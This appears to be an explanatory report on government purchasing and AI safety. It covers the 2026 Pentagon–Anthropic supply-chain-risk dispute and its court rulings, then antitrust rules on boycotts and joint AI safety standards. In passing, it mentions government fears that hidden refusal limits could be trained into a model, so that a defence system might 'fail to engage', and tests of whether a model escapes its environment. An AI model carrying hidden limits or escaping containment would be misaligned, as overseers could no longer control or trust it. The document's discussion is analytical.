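Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019, made some requirements compulsory for systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. Before using such a system, a federal department must rate its likely impact on a four-level scale. The government must also keep the right to test the system, including a supplier's proprietary software, and to let outsiders audit it when necessary. If a supplier won't accept these terms, the department has a reason to choose another. The directive doesn't cover a chatbot that only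 drafts an official's emails, even if it runs on the same model as a system that is covered.

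## What if a government customer wants fewer restrictions?

A government can use its buying power to press an AI developer to drop safety restrictions as well as to add them. In February 2026 the Trump administration banned Anthropic's products from federal agencies after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. One court struck down most of the ban in August, but in September another upheld the part that covers Pentagon work. Anthropic kept both restrictions and its revenue still grew, but a company that depended more on the government might have had to give in.

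### From a contract to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the terms for military users had always prohibited both uses, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). At first the Pentagon didn't treat those terms as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

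That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", and Anthropic gave up most of them. Its policy for military users already allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The Pentagon had therefore got nearly everything it wanted through ordinary bargaining before anyone made a threat.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If Anthropic still refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats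 implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

About an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a firm that repaired Navy ships from using Claude to answer emails from its civilian customers.

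On 4 March the Pentagon notified Anthropic that it had designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. That morning Emil Michael, the official negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

### The case for each side

The Pentagon held that a supplier must not decide which lawful operations the military can carry out. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. Michael said Anthropic had told officials in December that they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its restrictions. A commander facing a swarm of attacking drones couldn't wait for Anthropic to answer the phone. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use.

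Another argument for letting the government decide is that voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance, but not Anthropic's executives. The appeals court's majority made a similar point when it wrote that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

Anthropic replied that it had stated its restrictions openly and that they covered uses it considered unsafe. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes a possible autonomous attack in which Claude would identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met, and launch the strike by itself. Anthropic didn't think Claude was reliable enough for that. A promise to obey the law didn't resolve Anthropic's concern about surveillance, which was that the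 law predates what AI can do. For example, an analyst might lawfully read a few people's public posts, but a model could read everyone's and build a file on each person.

Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. So the veto argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, but a poor one for telling its contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

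### How both rulings can stand

Anthropic had to sue in two places because Congress requires challenges under one of the two laws to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) explains that the rest of the dispute went to Judge Rita Lin in California. Neither court was reviewing the other's decision.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
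|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Other actions under review | Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | None |
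| Main reason the Pentagon acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin read § 3252 as a law against covert attacks, not against a supplier arguing openly about its contract. She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. She called Hegseth's order to contractors a "secondary boycott", which pressures third parties to stop dealing with the target. The government conceded that no law authorised the order.

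The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, held that "manipulate" in § 4713 doesn't require bad intent. They thought the word covered Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks. They accepted that the company may have noble intentions and had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law, but said the risk depends on "what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

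The rulings are harder to reconcile on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority, which noted that Anthropic had argued for AI safety for years and that the Pentagon kept negotiating even after Amodei published an essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. The majority reasoned that the Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the term. Lin gave more weight to the memo in which the Pentagon said the risk had grown partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

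The two courts also assigned the burden of proof differently. Under Lin's test, once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have done the same without that speech. The majority required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. Because the courts reviewed different actions and neither binds the other, both rulings can remain in force.

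They also differed over whether Anthropic could interfere with a military system. The government first said the company might shut off or alter Claude during an operation, but dropped that claim after Anthropic gave evidence that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic could train hidden limits into a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The majority still thought officials could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

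That fear has some basis, since a test can miss a refusal that the testers never think to provoke. But the same fear applies to every developer's models, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than its competitors'.

### The dissent and the appeals

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation a "spectacular overreach", according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. She argued that "manipulate" should be read in light of the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously". On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk becoming an official national security threat.

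The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives an example of how broadly the majority's reading could apply. A software company that can cut off a customer for not paying could "deny" the government its product, and so might count as a supply chain risk. The law also requires the secretary to find that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But the majority accepted those findings for Anthropic without requiring the Pentagon to review its uses of Claude one by one, so these requirements may not restrain a future secretary much.

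For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, while the rest of the government can still buy Claude. It isn't always clear to contractors which uses are barred. For example, if a firm's payroll program runs on Claude, paying staff who work on a Pentagon project might count as using Claude to perform the contract. The National Law Review predicts that some firms will avoid the question by dropping Anthropic completely.

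On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In California the government had appealed against Lin's March preliminary order, but the appeals court there put the case on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

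### What the ban cost Anthropic

The lost contract was worth $200 million over two years, or about $75 million for nine months. That is 0.2% of the roughly $33 billion Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026. If the Pentagon had threatened only to stop buying, Anthropic would have had little financial reason to give in.

Hegseth's order to contractors made the threat much larger. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 corporate customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. One partner replaced Claude with a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. The Rainforest Action Network had put similar pressure on Boise Cascade through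 its customers, but it could threaten those customers only with bad publicity, while Hegseth could threaten Anthropic's with the loss of their Pentagon contracts.

Most of the feared losses don't seem to have happened. Anthropic's revenue for those nine months was about seven times its revenue for all of 2025, and the D.C. Circuit noted that investors reportedly valued the company at more than $900 billion. Consumers had also switched from ChatGPT to Claude in support of the refusal. When the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation in April, the judges already mentioned evidence that Anthropic might have gained from its stand, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

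But that growth doesn't show that Anthropic could have survived the whole ban. Lin suspended the broadest measures on 26 March, less than a month after they began, and she gave little weight to later revenue figures. The growth is better evidence that the company could manage without Pentagon work, because the § 4713 designation stayed in force throughout.

The government also still wanted Anthropic's products. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model it was supplying for defensive cybersecurity. White House officials discussed working together on it, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly started to use it. A customer's threat to leave is less convincing when the customer can't easily replace the product.

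Refusing would have been much harder for a smaller company. Suppose a start-up gets $40 million of its $50 million annual revenue from the military. If it refused the Pentagon's terms, it would lose that $40 million and might not last the five months between Lin's first order and her final ruling.

### What other suppliers accepted

Within hours of the ban, OpenAI agreed to let the government use its models for "all lawful purposes", with limits on surveillance that it later tightened. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". Mondaq reports that other rivals promoted their models for defence and classified work as agencies dropped Claude. Under Hegseth's January order, officials were to ask any rival that won a Pentagon contract to accept the same "any lawful use" term.

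Developers also have a collective action problem. If all the leading developers had refused the same two uses, the Pentagon would have had to accept the restrictions or settle for a weaker model. But each could win business by accepting what another had refused. Hegseth used this against Anthropic at the February meeting, when he said that many other suppliers had never raised its concerns.

In June 2026, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) gave developers another reason to accept fewer restrictions. It directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its AI policies. Tillipman points out that the order also covers contracts on which such a company is only a subcontractor. She adds that the government, unlike an ordinary customer, is the largest buyer and also writes the rules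 and controls access to the market.

The Pentagon used these purchasing powers to seek fewer restrictions, but another administration could use them to seek more. Since § 4713 covers manipulation by "any person", a future secretary might apply it to a developer whose security is so poor that outsiders could tamper with its models. Enforcing AI safety through government purchasing therefore depends on whether the people running the government want safety.

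### A contract written to withstand boycotts

A government customer can also use a contract to bar a supplier from later withdrawing or restricting its service. In 2021 Israel chose Google and Amazon for Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract worth about $1.2 billion. Israeli officials reportedly said at the time that its terms barred the companies from halting service because of boycott pressure or refusing to serve particular parts of the government.

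Pi and colleagues describe the 2021 campaign against Nimbus as one in which employees and professionals acted on ethical grounds, without waiting for immediate harm. If the contract term has been reported accurately, it raises C relative to M + D in the earlier comparison, because a company that gives in to a boycott must also face the consequences of breaking its contract.

Anthropic was freer to refuse because its terms had included the two restrictions from the start, and the Pentagon had to ask it to remove them. Employees or customers who want a developer to keep such limits would do best to press for them before the developer signs a contract, while it can still decline.

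## When is an organised refusal to buy illegal?

The US Constitution strongly protects Americans who peacefully boycott a company for political reasons. Companies have less freedom to act together, because antitrust law restricts group boycotts, or agreements among businesses not to deal with another business. A victim who sues successfully can collect three times its losses. States and cities can generally choose their suppliers, but federal law sometimes stops them from using purchases to punish a company for what it does elsewhere. No court seems to have ruled on a joint refusal to buy AI over safety, so the best guides are cases about gas heaters, office supplies and advertising.

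### Citizens

In March 1966, Black residents of Port Gibson, Mississippi, gave local officials a list of demands for racial equality. When the response didn't satisfy them, several hundred people voted to boycott the town's white merchants. Volunteers stood outside the shops and wrote down the names of Black customers, which organisers read aloud at a church. Seventeen merchants sued. A Mississippi judge ordered 130 defendants to pay about $1.25 million and made each of them liable for the whole sum.

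The U.S. Supreme Court overturned that judgment in *National Association for the Advancement of Colored People v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982). It held that the First Amendment protected the nonviolent parts of the boycott, including picketing, speeches and social pressure on people who kept shopping at the boycotted stores. A few boycotters had used violence, but the merchants could recover only the losses that unlawful conduct had caused, and nobody was liable just for belonging to the same group as a violent person.

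QuitGPT's organisers could therefore urge people to cancel ChatGPT and publish a list of companies that still pay for it. If a supporter smashed OpenAI's windows, that person would owe damages, but the others who had signed the pledge wouldn't owe anything for the broken windows. The protection may be a little weaker for an AI boycott than it was in Port Gibson, because the U.S. Supreme Court stressed that those boycotters were defending rights the Constitution guarantees, and it doesn't guarantee a well-sealed test environment.

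Courts have also distinguished between calling for a boycott and refusing to buy. In *Arkansas Times v. Waldrip* (2022), a federal appeals court upheld an Arkansas law that requires state contractors to certify that they aren't boycotting Israel. The court reasoned that a company's purchasing decisions aren't speech in themselves, though its public criticism is. On that view, a state could refuse contracts to companies that boycott a particular AI developer.

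The law protects boycotters much less when they want money for themselves. In 1983 about 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended people too poor to pay, agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees. They earned $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. The city gave in within two weeks and paid $35 for both. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the lawyers had broken antitrust law, even assuming that the old fees were unreasonably low and that the increase got defendants better lawyers. The lawyers were free to publicise their cause and lobby the city, but not to agree among themselves to refuse work until their pay went up.

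The ten specialists in the earlier example, the only people able to judge a model's answers in a narrow field, could face the same problem if they worked as independent contractors. Jointly refusing to help a developer until it paid them more would look a lot like what the Washington lawyers did. They would have a better case if they refused until it published its safety tests, because they would gain no more from success than anyone else.

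### Companies that agree on a standard

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing between competitors, as illegal per se, so showing that they did no harm is not a defence. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the damage to competition against the benefits to it. A company that decides by itself not to buy from someone hasn't made an agreement, so this part of the Act doesn't apply.

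An industry safety standard can lead to an illegal boycott. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke* (1961), a manufacturer of gas heaters twice failed to get the American Gas Association's seal of approval. It said that its burner was safer and more efficient than approved burners, that the tests weren't objective, and that its competitors had influenced them. Gas companies in the association refused to supply gas to anyone using the heater, so hardly anybody had a reason to buy one. The Supreme Court ruled that, if these allegations were true, the association and its members had broken the law.

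The Court became more tolerant of joint action in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). A purchasing cooperative of about 100 office supply shops had expelled one of its members without a hearing. The justices held that the expulsion wasn't illegal per se. They reserved per se treatment mainly for groups that have market power or control something a competitor needs, as the gas companies did. The lack of a hearing didn't make the expulsion illegal either, although a fair procedure can help a group show that it had a legitimate reason.

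*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a vote on a safety code. Indian Head made plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, and wanted the National Electrical Code to permit it in more buildings. Steel conduit makers recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers had technically followed the association's rules, but the Supreme Court refused to exempt them from antitrust law because people with a financial interest in keeping plastic conduit off the market had taken control of the vote.

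Companies can't rely on good intentions as a defence. In the Washington lawyers' case, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated its view that competition improves "quality, service, safety, and durability" as well as price. Buyers who jointly refuse an unsafe product therefore do better to argue that their standard helps competition, for instance by letting them compare developers whose safety they couldn't otherwise judge. Arguing that the standard protects strangers from an escaped model would help them less, even if that is the whole reason for it, because the rule of reason is about competition.

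### What a lawful joint standard would need

A joint AI standard would be legally safest if developers, customers and independent experts could all help write it, and if no group with a financial interest could control the vote. A developer that failed should get written reasons and a chance to appeal. The criteria should be specific enough that different auditors would apply them in the same way. For example, "An outside team spent ten days trying to get a model out of the test environment and failed" is much better than "the developer takes safety seriously".

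Each buyer should then decide for itself whether to use the standard and what to do about a developer that fails it. This may weaken enforcement, because a developer that fails might keep most of its customers. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety was effective partly because all 29 of its members suspended an unsafe factory together, but AI buyers who copied that rule would be agreeing on a group boycott.

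A law passed in 2004 gives some protection to organisations that develop standards through an open and balanced process. Courts must judge their standard-setting under the rule of reason, and an organisation that has notified the government pays only actual damages instead of triple. The law does not protect the companies that take part in the organisation.

Buyers can also lobby together for legislation. In *Noerr* (1961), a case about a railway publicity campaign against truckers, the Supreme Court held that competitors may jointly lobby for a law even if they want it to hurt a rival. A group of banks could therefore campaign for compulsory AI audits with little antitrust risk, and if they succeeded, they would not need to organise a boycott.

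### The advertisers that X sued

In 2019 members of the World Federation of Advertisers founded the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which negotiated the definitions of harmful content that Facebook accepted after the 2020 advertising boycott. When Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and loosened its content rules, many advertisers left. X, as Twitter was by then called, sued the federation in August 2024 and later added companies such as Mars, Nestlé and Lego as defendants. X alleged that the defendants had organised an illegal boycott that cost it billions of dollars.

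X argued that GARM's rules required members to agree in advance to act together, according to MLex's *X Corp. says advertisers can't dodge US group boycott claims* (2025). The companies replied that each had made its own decision. They also said antitrust law doesn't oblige anyone to keep buying from a platform that is getting worse, according to Claims Journal's *X Advertisers From Nestle to Shell Deny Musk’s Boycott Claims in Suit* (2025).

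On 26 March 2026, Judge Jane Boyle dismissed X's lawsuit over an alleged advertiser boycott. Mekelburg, in *Elon Musk's X loses case alleging advertiser boycott of its platform*, quotes her finding that X hadn't alleged any plan to help a competing social media company corner the market. She wrote that the advertisers had merely decided not to buy from X "for their own advertising needs", according to MediaPost's *Musk Taps Former U.S. Solicitor General To Represent X* (2026). This reasoning would help a hospital or bank that refused an AI model for its own use, since it would have no interest in which developer won the business instead.

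The dismissal may be overturned. In August, X asked the federal appeals court for Texas to revive the case, arguing that Boyle "asked the wrong questions and gave the wrong answers", according to Koenig (2026), in *X Corp. Asks 5th Circ. To Revive Advertiser Boycott Suit*. The law professor John Yun (2026) supports X in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, arguing that when members of a trade association bargain jointly, they directly harm the company they bargain with, whether or not one of its competitors gains.

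The American Antitrust Institute, which supports neither side, thinks Boyle confused the question of whether the alleged boycott reduced competition with the question of whether that reduction caused X's losses. X would have to show the latter because it is a private company suing for damages. The institute says X has met that requirement, and takes no position on whether the alleged boycott reduced competition. The brands have asked the appeals court to uphold the dismissal, according to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*.

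X achieved a lot without winning in court. The federation announced within days of the lawsuit that it would close GARM. In July 2026, four months after the dismissal, the federation settled with X and promised not to revive GARM or start anything similar, according to Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (2026). A coalition of AI buyers could likewise shut down because of the cost of a lawsuit that it would probably have won.

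### The orders against advertising agencies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, has acted against agencies that buy advertising for other companies. As a condition of allowing Omnicom to acquire its competitor Interpublic for $13.5 billion, the FTC (2025) barred Omnicom from withholding advertising from publishers because of their political or ideological views, unless an individual client expressly tells it to.

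In April 2026 the FTC and eight states sued three more agencies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. The FTC's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the six biggest agencies, which handled 52% of American media spending in 2023, agreed on a common "Brand Safety Floor" that steered money away from sites they said carried misinformation. Agencies normally compete to offer clients the best way of avoiding unsuitable sites. The FTC argues that the agreement ended this competition, and that clients lost the chance of better and cheaper tools.

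The three agencies settled. Dentsu admitted no wrongdoing, and the FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to Dentsu US, Inc* (2026) bars it for ten years from agreeing with other agencies to restrict business with publishers over their news or political content. Dentsu can still follow a client's own list of sites to avoid, even a political one, but it can't offer that list to other clients. Havas later accepted similar terms, so all six agencies are now under such orders, according to the FTC.

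Because the agencies settled, no court has decided whether the FTC's theory is right. The theory would apply most directly to firms that sell advice on AI safety. If the six largest consultancies agreed to recommend only models that passed one test, they would no longer compete over whose test was best. A bank choosing a model for itself is more like the advertisers that X sued. Still, AI buyers would be wise to keep political content out of a joint standard. A test of whether a model escapes its environment is much less likely to attract this kind of case than a test of whether it spreads misinformation.

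### How Europe treats agreements on sustainability

European competition law gives companies clearer instructions. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors include a "soft safe harbour" for agreements on sustainability standards, such as a promise to stop using a polluting material. An agreement that meets six conditions is unlikely to break the rules:

1. The procedure is transparent, and all interested competitors can take part.
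2. Companies that don't want to join don't have to comply.
3. Participants can set themselves stricter standards.
4. They exchange only the sensitive commercial information that the standard requires.
5. Outsiders can get access to the standard on fair terms.
6. The standard doesn't significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the participants have no more than 20% of any market it affects.

Companies that do not meet a condition can still defend their agreement by showing that its benefits outweigh the harm to competition. The Commission will count some benefits to society, such as cleaner air, if the people who enjoy them largely overlap with the customers who pay for the standard. This approach recognises external harm more than American law does. But if European banks raised their fees to pay for AI containment, they would have to show that their own customers were among those it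 protected.

The guidelines don't mention AI safety. Their definition of sustainability is open-ended and includes human rights and resilient infrastructure, so buyers could argue that it covers preventing an AI system from attacking power grids. They would probably find it harder to argue that it covers a standard for the accuracy of a bank's chatbot.

### Five banks and one clause

Suppose five American banks each spend $100 million a year on AI models, and all put the same clause in their contracts, requiring developers to pass an independent test of how well they contain unreleased models. The identical wording isn't illegal in itself. The table shows which other facts would matter.

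| Fact | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| How the banks came to use the clause | Each chose it from a public standard | They promised each other to adopt it |
| Who wrote the standard | A body open to developers, buyers and researchers | The five banks, in private |
| What developers must do | Pass a published test | Convince the banks that they are responsible |
| What happens after a failure | Each bank decides for itself | All five stop buying |
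| What the banks discuss | Test methods | Prices, budgets and plans to switch supplier |
| Other interests | None of them sells AI models | One owns a competing developer |

If a developer fails the test in March, one bank might suspend its contract, another might allow 90 days for repairs, and a third might keep using the model to detect fraud because it has no substitute. Their different responses would be good evidence that they hadn't agreed on a boycott. The banks could also point out that New York's financial regulator expects them to address AI in their vendor contracts, so each has its own reason to act.

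If all five banks cancel on the same day after a conference call, they face much more legal risk. The developer would lose $500 million in annual revenue, or $250 million in profit at a 50% margin. If a court found the boycott illegal and accepted the lost profit as the measure of damages, triple damages would be $750 million, and the developer could collect the whole amount from any one of the banks. A bank's lawyers will weigh that risk against the benefit of better containment, most of which goes to other people.

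The banks' market power would depend on how a court defined the market. If businesses spend $100 billion a year on AI models, the five banks account for 0.5% of that spending, and a developer they rejected could easily find other customers. But if the case concerned a specialised model that only large banks buy, they might account for 60% of sales, and their refusal could ruin the developer. The smaller their share, the better their chance of avoiding per se treatment and winning under the rule of reason.

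The banks should also avoid adding a demand for lower prices. If they agreed to refuse to buy without both a safety test and a 20% discount, a court could treat the discount as price-fixing by buyers, however good the test was. They could reduce the uncertainty by asking the Justice Department, before they start, whether it would object to their plan. Such a review takes time and doesn't stop a developer from suing, but it would be reasonable to request one for the proposal for common buyer terms.

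### States and cities

A state that buys AI faces a different legal question, which is whether federal law overrides its purchasing rules. Courts generally let a state choose suppliers as a private buyer would, but they are less willing to let it use its purchases to regulate.

In two labour law cases, the Supreme Court distinguished between a state using its purchases to punish companies and a state managing its own project. Wisconsin refused to buy from companies that had broken federal labour law three times within five years. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Court struck the rule down because the state was adding its own punishment to the one Congress had chosen. In the *Boston Harbor* case (1993), a Massachusetts agency running a $6.1 billion clean-up required its contractors to accept a labour agreement that banned strikes. The Court allowed this because the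 agency wanted to finish its own project on time, as a private developer might.

In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Court held that a federal sanctions law overrode a state boycott. Massachusetts had generally barred its agencies from buying from companies that did business in Burma, which had a military government. Congress then passed its own sanctions and let the president adjust them. The Court found that the state's boycott interfered with the president's control over the pressure on Burma.

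California's order N-5-26 calls for certifications covering AI suppliers' safeguards. Where these concern products the state will use, they resemble the Boston Harbor agreement. The order also raises the possibility of suspending contractors that a court has found to have violated privacy or civil liberties, which looks more like Wisconsin's blacklist. A requirement to contain unreleased models would fall between the two. California could argue that an escaped model might attack the state's computers, but a developer could reply that the state was regulating the developer's laboratory.

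The developer would also need a federal law that conflicts with the state's rule. *Gould* depended on a detailed labour statute and *Crosby* on the Burma sanctions, and Congress has passed nothing comparable on AI safety. A president's preference for lighter regulation can't override state law without some authority from Congress or the Constitution.

President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws, but has mostly left procurement alone. In December 2025 he ordered officials to draft a federal law that would override many state rules but spare states' "procurement and use of AI". The White House's legislative proposals of March 2026 made a similar exception for a state's own use of AI.

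The December order's exception for procurement applies only to the proposed legislation. The order also set up a Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws, and directed officials to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws they consider onerous. Neither of those provisions exempts procurement. If Congress passes a law, California will have a stronger legal case for setting conditions on the AI it buys than for barring a developer from state contracts over unrelated work.
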